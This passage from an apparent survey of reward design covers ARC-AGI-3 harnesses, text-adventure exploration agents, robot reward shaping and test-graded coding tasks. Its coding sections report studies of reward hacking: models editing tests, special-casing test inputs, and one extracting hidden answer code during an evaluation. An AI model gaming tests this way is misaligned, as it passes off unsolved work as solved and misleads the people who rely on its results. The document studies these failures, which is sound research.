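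OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter gives GPT-6 Astra the same two features. With the adapter, the model scores at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort, including with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, it scores 62.7 percent at maximum effort, 35.2 percent with no reasoning and 17.5 percent at low effort. One reason it scores lower at low effort than with no reasoning may be that a model that can't reason privately must reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

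The 62.7 percent score is for a model that retains only what it writes down, using an interface that is the same for every company. The 99.9 percent score also relies on a memory system that OpenAI designed for the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with the 62.7 percent, which also came from the standard harness.

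The adapter gives the model no information about the games, however. It also makes the test closer to the human version in one respect, since people also remember their thoughts between moves. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". He finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

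With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

### Text adventures

In a text adventure, the player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "take sword". Jericho is a collection of these games for testing agents. One of them, Zork1, accepts commands of up to five words from a vocabulary of 697, which allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ word sequences per turn. Almost all of them are nonsense, and a language model can distinguish these from sensible commands.

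Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune introduced Intelligent Go-Explore in 2024. Like Go-Explore, it keeps an archive of stored states, but a language model chooses which one to revisit and what to do there. Go-Explore uses visit counts to choose a state and then takes random actions.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) extends this idea in an agent called GLoW. The agent keeps its five best playthroughs in full, and a language model looks for places where several of them got stuck. Each place gets two ratings, one for the points the agent has already earned from there and one for the points it might earn if it got past the obstacle. The agent then picks a stored state that fits these ratings and replays the commands that led to it.

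From that state it makes three attempts of up to 50 steps. After each attempt, the language model does a form of credit assignment in words, comparing the results and noting which choices accounted for the differences. In Zork1, for example, a troll blocks the way beyond the cellar. Taking the sword earns no reward by itself, but comparing attempts with and without it shows that it helps.

Kim and Hwang tested GLoW and their own version of Intelligent Go-Explore with GPT-4.1-mini. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, played 20 separate games of 50 steps. XTX is a reinforcement learning agent that also builds on Go-Explore. The scores for the language-model agents are averages of three runs.

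| | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the game | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800,000 |
| Zork1 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Detective | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |

GLoW came close to XTX or passed it in four of these six games with 800 times fewer steps. The true ratio is probably smaller, because GLoW's 50-step attempts seem to account for its entire step budget, which would leave the steps it replays to return to a stored state uncounted. Its results varied a lot between runs, especially in Enchanter.

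The archive made a large difference in Deephome and Detective but did not help in Zork1, where Intelligent Go-Explore did slightly worse than ReAct. Using a language model to choose promising states was therefore not always enough. When Kim and Hwang removed the comparison of attempts from GLoW, its score in Ludicorp fell from 73.7 to 54.7, but its score in Zork1 fell only to 70.

All these agents received a list of commands the game would accept. With that list, even ReAct did about as well in Zork1 as several reinforcement learning agents, although earlier studies had reported scores near zero for language models. As in ARC-AGI-3, some of the seemingly poor exploration came from how the researchers connected the model to the game.

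### Mistakes in exploration

Better memory doesn't remove every weakness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested which parts of exploration a model does badly by giving it tools for each part and then taking them away. Their agent works in a loop:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen after any action.
2. A tool runs the program on every past action and lists the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it.
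3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. Another tool carries out the plan and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

They removed one part at a time on the ten longest public ARC-AGI-3 games, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools | 72.9% |
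| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In the last version, the model's most serious mistake was that it often carried on with its old plan after a result contradicted its expectations. 58 percent of its actions came after such a contradiction. In one game, it assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

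Short-sighted planning was a separate problem. On another level, the version without search worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full version, even though its program correctly predicted all 252 past results.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar weakness on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which players lose lives for wrong answers. With medium reasoning effort and no special tools, it won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives. With the tools, it won 19 and lost 34 lives. At maximum effort, it won 19 games without the tools and 21 with them, so longer reasoning corrected most of the problem.

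These findings are more informative about current systems than the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. They also show that a model can know enough to solve a game and still explore it carelessly.

The headline result of Zeng and colleagues should be treated with more caution. With Claude Fable 5, their tools raised the score from 58.7 to 99.2 percent, but only on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and can be studied by anyone designing a harness. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built around known games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize (2026) also reports that a winner in its current contest found the public games an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

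In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) goes further and claims that simple tricks, such as repeating one action, are enough for all 25 public games. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's tests of random play, and Liew has not confirmed how one of the wins happened.

### Knowledge in place of search

Rewards in ARC-AGI-3 are sparse, but a language model can learn from what each action does to the screen even before it completes a level. A model that already has concepts of objects, counters and obstacles may need only one or two tries to guess a rule, where an untrained network would need thousands. Using the tools of Zeng and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 finished all 183 public levels with 57 percent of the actions that people needed, without any change to its weights.

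Some of this knowledge may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the jump to 30 percent, but The Decoder notes that the company developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, and considers targeted reinforcement learning a plausible cause. Gains on a private set of puzzle games were smaller. The foundation warns in its paper that companies could train on large numbers of lookalike games. If they did, the models explore efficiently during play partly because they explored at great length during training, which the score does not count. In Jericho, the models may even have read solutions, since walkthroughs of Zork have been online for decades.

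Exploration during play also depends on how well the agent preserves what it finds. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 hidden gems, GPT-6 Astra, using Zeng and colleagues' tools, learned after about 2,600 actions that the player slides on ice until something stops it. It wrote this rule into its program and, about 25,000 actions later, used it to plan a 38-step route through a different ice maze. By then the model had summarised and discarded its conversation at least 20 times.

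After 36 hours, this agent had collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. After 20,673 actions, it had 30 gems, while the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool had 23. Both had found fewer than a third of the gems by that point, so a model that plays small puzzles better than most people still has difficulty exploring a large world with few rewards.

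## Robot manipulation: rewarding completion or rewarding progress

Robot engineers can often avoid a sparse reward. They usually know where an object is and where it should go, so they can reward the robot for getting closer. But the robot may then learn a different task from the one they intended. The main argument for sparse rewards is that they have higher *specification fidelity*, which is how closely the behaviour that maximises a reward matches what the designer wanted.

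### The argument for rewarding only the result

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make this argument in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook (2018), where they write that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". If a chess program earned points for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them even if that meant losing the game. A designer who knows that captures are usually useful should build this into the program's initial policy or value estimates, which experience can correct.

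A reward for the result alone leaves the method open, so the robot may find a better method than the designer thought of. It also has fewer parts that can go wrong, since every extra term needs a definition, a measurement and a weight. If a reward involved ten such choices, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40 percent.

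### A staged reward for stacking bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When the arm earned a reward only for stacked bricks, it made no progress, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it. The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier stages:

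| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With these three rewards, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack. It learned the full task only when the reward also included two terms that rose smoothly with progress. One grew to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick, and the other grew from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the second brick.

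While designing this reward, Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected behaviours. One arm learned a grip that made stacking impossible. Another flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is also high when the brick is upside down.

A third arm grasped the brick but would not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. The numbers in the final design show how strong this temptation can be. Suppose the arm is holding the brick just above the other one with 100 steps left. If it hovers there, it earns 0.5 per step, or 50 in total. If it tries to stack, suppose that it spends 10 steps lowering and releasing the brick without any reward, and that a failed attempt earns nothing more. With a probability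 of success q, the attempt is worth

q · 90 · 1 = 90q

Stacking yields more reward than hovering only if the success rate q is above 56 percent. An arm that is still learning to stack will succeed less often than that, so it gets more reward by hovering. If the designer had given the 1 point only once and then ended the episode, hovering would yield 50 times as much reward as stacking, even for an arm that never failed.

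With a reward for completion alone, these behaviours would have earned nothing, and any grip or path that ended in a stack would have earned the reward. Popov and colleagues got the arm to learn from this reward by starting each episode at a random point along the path of an already trained controller. All ten training runs succeeded within a million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated arms. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper was not enough. As in the backward algorithm for Montezuma's Revenge, the designer's knowledge went into the starting points instead of the reward, but this required a controller that could already do the task.

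Rewards for progress can also work well. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a real robot arm learned in under two hours to stack a Lego block it was already holding. A shaping term, an extra reward that guides learning, helped it do so.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

A robot can also learn from a completion reward without a trained controller if it makes better use of its failures. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, gave the policy its goal as an extra input, so one network could aim for any position. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a mark 40 cm away, but the puck stops after 25 cm:

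1. The robot stores the attempt with a reward of −1 at every step, because the puck never reached the mark.
2. The algorithm makes a copy of the attempt and changes the goal to 25 cm.
3. It recalculates the rewards. The steps at which the puck is at 25 cm now earn 0 instead of −1, so the copy records a success.
4. The agent trains on both versions, using a relative of Q-learning that can learn from actions the robot took for another purpose.

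The relabelling is valid because the goal has no effect on the physics. The same push would have moved the puck 25 cm whatever the robot was aiming for. The network learns from many such examples how hard to push for different distances. The goals that the robot reaches by accident also become harder as it improves, even though the designer's definition of success doesn't change.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string, and the agent has to produce a given target string. A deep Q-network solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A novelty bonus would not help much with long strings, since even a 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values.

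They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. With only the binary reward, the learning algorithm solved none of these tasks, and adding a novelty bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. The best version added four copies of each step, each relabelled with a goal that the object reached later in the same attempt.

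The researchers also replaced the binary reward with several shaped rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Arms trained with these rewards solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling, possibly because success depended on the object's final position, whereas the shaped rewards also depended on its path. They also penalised clumsy early pushes, and some arms learned not to touch the box.

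This is good evidence against simple distance rewards, but it doesn't show that binary rewards are easier to learn from in general. The binary reward also failed when the researchers left out relabelling. They acknowledge that successful work on difficult manipulation tasks usually used more complicated rewards, such as the one for stacking bricks.

Relabelling also needs failures that achieve something. If the gripper never moves the box, the relabelled goal is the place where the box already was, and the robot learns nothing about moving it. In the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore began half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these favourable starts, and hindsight replay then always failed at lifting. (Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could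 do without them if some of the targets were on the table.)

On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small random errors in the positions it received, it succeeded in all five.

### Slower learning, better results

Another way to reward completion is to subtract 1 at every step until the robot reaches its goal. The reward is the same at each step, so only length distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this *minimum-time* reward with a dense reward for getting closer to the target. The experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to move its fingertip to a target and keep it there, with 30 training runs per reward.

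The arm learned faster and more consistently with the dense reward, but the minimum-time reward produced better final policies. These policies reached a large target about three times as fast and a small one about twice as fast, and they stayed on the target longer. On the small target, they even scored higher on the dense reward.

However, the comparison was not completely even. A minimum-time episode ended only when the fingertip was on the target and almost motionless, while the dense reward had no such condition. The arm probably learned to stop properly because of this condition, which would explain at least part of the minimum-time reward's advantage in keeping the fingertip on the target.

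Vasan and colleagues trained two robot arms and two wheeled robots from camera images with the minimum-time reward. All four learned to reach their targets from scratch, using 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience each, not counting resets. On the two arms, the final policies were slightly faster and stayed on target longer than policies trained with a dense reward.

The robots could learn this way because even random movements sometimes reached the goal. The researchers looked for at least 10 successes in 20,000 random steps before they began training. They could often get more successes by changing the time limit, since an early restart helps a robot that is stuck in an unhelpful position. One arm reached its target about 13 times with a limit of 6 seconds and about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. These were all reaching tasks. A task like brick stacking, where random movements almost never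 succeed, would fail this test.

### How experts design rewards

Engineers usually adjust a dense reward until the robot does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how well this works. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world.

The agent must avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only where the food is, and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and the water is in a different corner from the food. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

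In 53 percent of cases, the reward was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, meaning that the best policy under that reward was not the best policy for the task. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy is to drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there and about 1 per step for the ten or so steps before it gets thirsty. It then loses 1 per step on the way back. The trip averages about 0.1 per step, while drinking earns up to 0.3.

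Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants judged how good each state was on its own, as this one did. But the agent maximises the total reward over many steps, so a small reward for a state it can stay in may outweigh a large reward it has to travel to reach.

Ninety-seven percent of the participants added rewards for intermediate states, although the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers offered a bonus for the best total performance during training, which gave participants a reason to speed up learning.

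The study also found that many rewards were *overfit*, meaning they worked well with one algorithm but badly with others. In one of the researchers' own experiments, a reward produced about 139,000 steps without hunger with a variant of the deep Q-network, but only about 15,000 with A2C, an actor-critic method. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking of 5,196 rewards, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings.

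The researchers could check for overfitting in 22 participants, and 15 of them had overfit their reward. But the test was easy to fail, because the researchers counted a reward as overfit if any other reward the participant had tried did clearly better with any one of three standard algorithms. A participant who picked at random among the rewards they had tried would often have failed too.

The 53 percent figure is more convincing, though it comes from a single artificial task in which the designer had to choose only four numbers and knew exactly what counted as success. Designers of robot rewards usually have more terms to set and are less certain about the goal, so there is little reason to expect them to make fewer mistakes.

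### What a completion reward leaves out

A simple completion reward can omit things the designer cares about. A robot that earns a reward of 1 for stacking two bricks still earns 1 if it knocks a glass off the table on the way. Researchers call such unintended damage a *negative side effect*. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters lava, a kind of terrain its designer never considered. The designer's reward assigns lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

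Side effects weaken the claim that a completion reward faithfully describes the task. They are not a reason to prefer a reward for progress, however, because dense rewards also fail to penalize damage unless the designer adds a term for every kind.

Discounting adds another preference that the designer may not have intended. Suppose a robot can grab an object quickly, with an 80 percent chance of success after 10 steps, or carefully, with a 95 percent chance after 40 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, the two methods are worth

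0.80 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72 and 0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.64

The robot therefore learns the less reliable method. At the brick-stacking arm's 20 steps per second, this saves a second and a half but quadruples the failure rate. With a discount factor of 0.999, the careful method has the higher value, 0.91 compared with 0.79. Engineers often choose the discount factor to make learning stable, without considering how it weighs speed against reliability. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox lists discounting as a source of misalignment, along with shaping and trial-and-error design.

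Even without a discount, the designer must decide how much speed should matter. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, with no discount. A slow escape earns as much as a fast one, so the robot has no reason to improve once it always gets out. The minimum-time reward fixes this but favours speed even more strongly in the grasping example. If the robot can retry after each failure and a reset takes 20 steps, the quick method needs 17.5 steps on average and the careful one about 43. The quick method is the right choice if failures only waste time, but not if the robot drops something fragile.

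Defenders of completion rewards can reply that the designer can add constraints to the outcome, so that the robot earns its 1 only if the bricks are stacked and nothing else on the table has moved. The robot can still choose how to stack the bricks, and it still earns nothing for hovering. This also avoids the problem with the rescue robot, which stayed put because its designer penalised damage. If damage only cancels the reward, a robot that rarely succeeds has no penalty to avoid by staying still.

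Constraints make the reward sparser. If a robot early in training stacks the bricks in 2 percent of attempts and leaves everything else in place in a quarter of those, its success rate falls to 0.5 percent. The designer also has to foresee each kind of damage, since a constraint against breaking glasses would not keep an agent out of lava.

### Rewards for progress that preserve the task

There is an important exception to the argument against rewarding progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its *potential*, which is higher in more promising states. At each step, the robot receives the usual reward plus

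F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old state, s′ the new one and γ the discount factor. The robot gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves.

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the extra rewards add only −Φ(first state) to the return. The robot can't change its first state, so this shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change the policies' ranking.

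Suppose the designer turns the 0.5 that the arm earned for hovering above the second brick into a potential. Without discounting, the arm gains a total of 0.5 for picking up a brick and bringing it above the second one. It gains nothing more for hovering there, however long it stays, and loses the 0.5 when the episode ends. Stacking still earns the completion reward, so it is always the better choice for an arm that can do it.

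The same rule prevents a well-known failure. In his 2016 lecture slides on the paper, Klassen describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. It gained reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away. With a potential, riding away would have cancelled the reward it had gained.

For Q-learning with a table, adding potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect as adding the potential Φ to the initial value estimates. This kind of shaping therefore puts the designer's knowledge in the initial values, as Sutton and Barto recommend, even though it looks like a change to the reward.

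The guarantee covers only the best policy, and a robot that learns imperfectly may still end up with a worse one. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning by leading the robot towards dead ends. The guarantee doesn't apply to the failed distance rewards of Andrychowicz and colleagues, because those replaced the reward for success instead of adding to it. Potential-based shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward, so an arm that could knock over a glass without penalty can still do so.

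## Coding tasks graded by tests: when the outcome check is wrong

Coding agents usually get their reward from tests, which are short programs that run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, and how accurately it reflects the intended task depends entirely on the tests.

Tests can fail code that does what the task asked for, which is a *false rejection*, or pass code that doesn't, which is a *false acceptance*.

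### Correct code that fails

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a written report of a problem, and has to fix the problem. It never sees the tests, which come from the project's own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked features the description didn't mention. One description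 mentioned a single bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to all 500 problems. But OpenAI found 82 with flawed tests, which is 16 percent of the total. The best models solved 80.9 percent at the time, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Tests that wrongly reject correct solutions can therefore reward an agent for having seen the answer before.

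OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 percent. The company estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

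The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks it passed have tests that are too easy, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

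During training, false rejections make rewards sparser than correct solutions. Suppose an agent repairs a bug in 60 percent of its attempts but uses the function name the tests require in only one of every 20 repairs. It earns a reward in 3 percent of attempts, and the update reinforces choosing that name more than repairing the bug.

Fu measured a similar effect in mathematics, where most of the apparent sparsity came from the answer check. The training reward accepted answers only in a fixed format, and the untrained model scored 3.5 percent. When Fu graded the same outputs by meaning, the score was 43.4 percent. If all problems were equally hard, 87 percent of groups of four answers would receive no reward under the format check, compared with 10 percent when graded by meaning.

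A format rule is a fairly mild fault because it is the same for every problem, so the model can learn it early in training. The name of a hidden function changes from problem to problem, so the model can't learn it in the same way.

### Wrong code that passes

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for false acceptances by having language models try to write code that passed the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each successful attempt alongside the project's own fix to see whether the two behaved differently.

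| Attacker | Tasks with a passing attack that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The last column is better evidence of wrong code, since two correct repairs can behave differently in cases that nobody specified. Both attackers faced the same tests and had the same instructions, so the stronger model found more of the gaps in the tests. Both also saw some of the tests and the beginning of the correct repair, which an ordinary agent would not see.

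Rajan therefore also examined code that agents had written without any instruction to attack. Other researchers had trained a coding model on attempts selected because they passed the tests. A language model judged 6.9 percent of 873 such attempts to be wrong repairs. With a second model's review, the figure is 6.4 percent if both models must agree and 10.5 percent if either judgement is enough. In another training set, the rate was 5.4 percent. One wrong repair detected the test's random numbers and returned prepared answers. No person checked the judgements, so the rates are approximate.

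It is less clear how much harm such examples do. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points. But the harm may appear elsewhere, as Rajan also cites research which found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment, meaning undesirable behaviour outside the original tasks. Anthropic studied this question in 2025. The two findings are compatible because a model can keep its programming ability while its behaviour gets worse.

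### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, cites two 2025 reports of reward hacking by leading models on coding and optimisation tasks. One is by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, and the other is by METR, which evaluates AI models. But on an ordinary task, telling a hack from a solution takes careful inspection.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tests that no honest solution can pass. It either changes one expected result, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 has to return 5, or adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent can read and edit the tests, but is told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any that are flawed. An agent that passes must therefore have broken its instructions.

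GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been changed, and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one changed result. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the output needed to pass it, or that returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

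The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92 percent when told to pass all tests and 1 percent when told to stop at a flawed one. On SWE-bench, its rate was still 54 percent under the strict wording, but fell to 9 percent when it had the option to flag the task for a person and quit. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

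Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks and kept agents from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from writing code for the specific test cases.

More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers can apparently reduce cheating even as models become more capable. All these models date from 2025. The experiment measures how finished models behave, so it doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

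### One model, three measurements

A high rate of cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

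| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. The highest includes credit for work the model didn't do. METR had not detected a higher rate of cheating in any other public model it tested with the same software.

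### Why training finds the gap

An outcome reward avoids the errors that come with intermediate reward terms, but any error in its single check affects the whole reward. Training also generates so many answers that even rare exploits of such errors can appear. If one answer in 100,000 exploits a gap in the tests, a person who reads 1,000 answers has a 1 percent chance of seeing an example, while a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million answers, would produce about 53.

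Group comparison gives these rare answers a large influence on training. An exploit that is the only success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would. If eight other attempts solve the task, the exploit and the eight solutions each get only 0.88. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve. A method that explores more widely finds more gaps in the tests as well as more correct solutions.

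Better tests can close a gap, but they may also reject correct solutions that the old tests accepted. Rajan had a language model write additional tests to block the attacks it had found, and 61.9 percent of them also rejected the project's correct repair. Such tests are easy to identify and discard by running them on that repair first, though a test that accepts it may still reject other correct solutions. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker still found gaps in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

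Designers can also protect the grader. *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the program from the agent's source code, prevents the agent's code from writing to the reward file, and gives zero if the tests don't run. It also changes some publicly available tests so that memorised answers fail. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants known weaknesses in 89 tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

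### Fixed rules or a learned grader

A neural network trained to judge answers could recognise a correct solution in an unexpected form and avoid many false rejections. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not use such graders for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the grader to counter this would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the whole training process.

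The difference is probably because a program that compares a number with the known answer accepts very few wrong outputs. A neural network scores any text, including text unlike anything in its training data, so a model has many more ways to get an undeserved high score.

DeepSeek could not grade everything with fixed rules, so it used learned graders to train the final R1 model to be helpful and harmless in general conversation. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of its words in the intended language, to prevent the language mixing seen in R1-Zero. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek accepted that to make the answers readable.

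DeepSeek objects to using learned graders under heavy training, whether they grade final answers or individual steps. The objection does not settle whether a reward should depend on the steps.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Tests of the finished code can't show how the agent produced it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that an agent may find the original fix in a project's history and submit it. Better tests wouldn't catch this, because the code is correct. Someone who only wants the bug fixed may not mind, but an agent rewarded for this learns to look for existing fixes, which a new bug won't have.

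*Process supervision* grades the steps of a solution, either alongside the result or instead of it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared it with outcome supervision on school mathematics problems. Their outcome-trained model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right final answer. Their process-trained model imitated complete solutions written by people. Annotators then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

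The first two rows of the table use each model's most common answer from 96 attempts. In the other rows, a grader trained only on whether final answers were correct helped choose the answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
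| Human solutions, with grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Learned grader as the reward, with grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of supervision produced similar numbers of correct answers, but the outcome-trained model more often reached them by faulty reasoning. In one problem that asked for a total over two days, it correctly multiplied the daily total by two, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because the annotators sometimes disagreed. The 19.8 percent is the average of 7.9 percent, the share in which both annotators saw a mistake, and 31.7 percent, the share in which at least one did.

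Outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human input per problem, instead of a whole solution. The last row suggests that even these short labels can teach a grader a lot. The grader's verdicts on individual steps matched human judgements of those steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to check the reasoning because that was easier than solving the problem.

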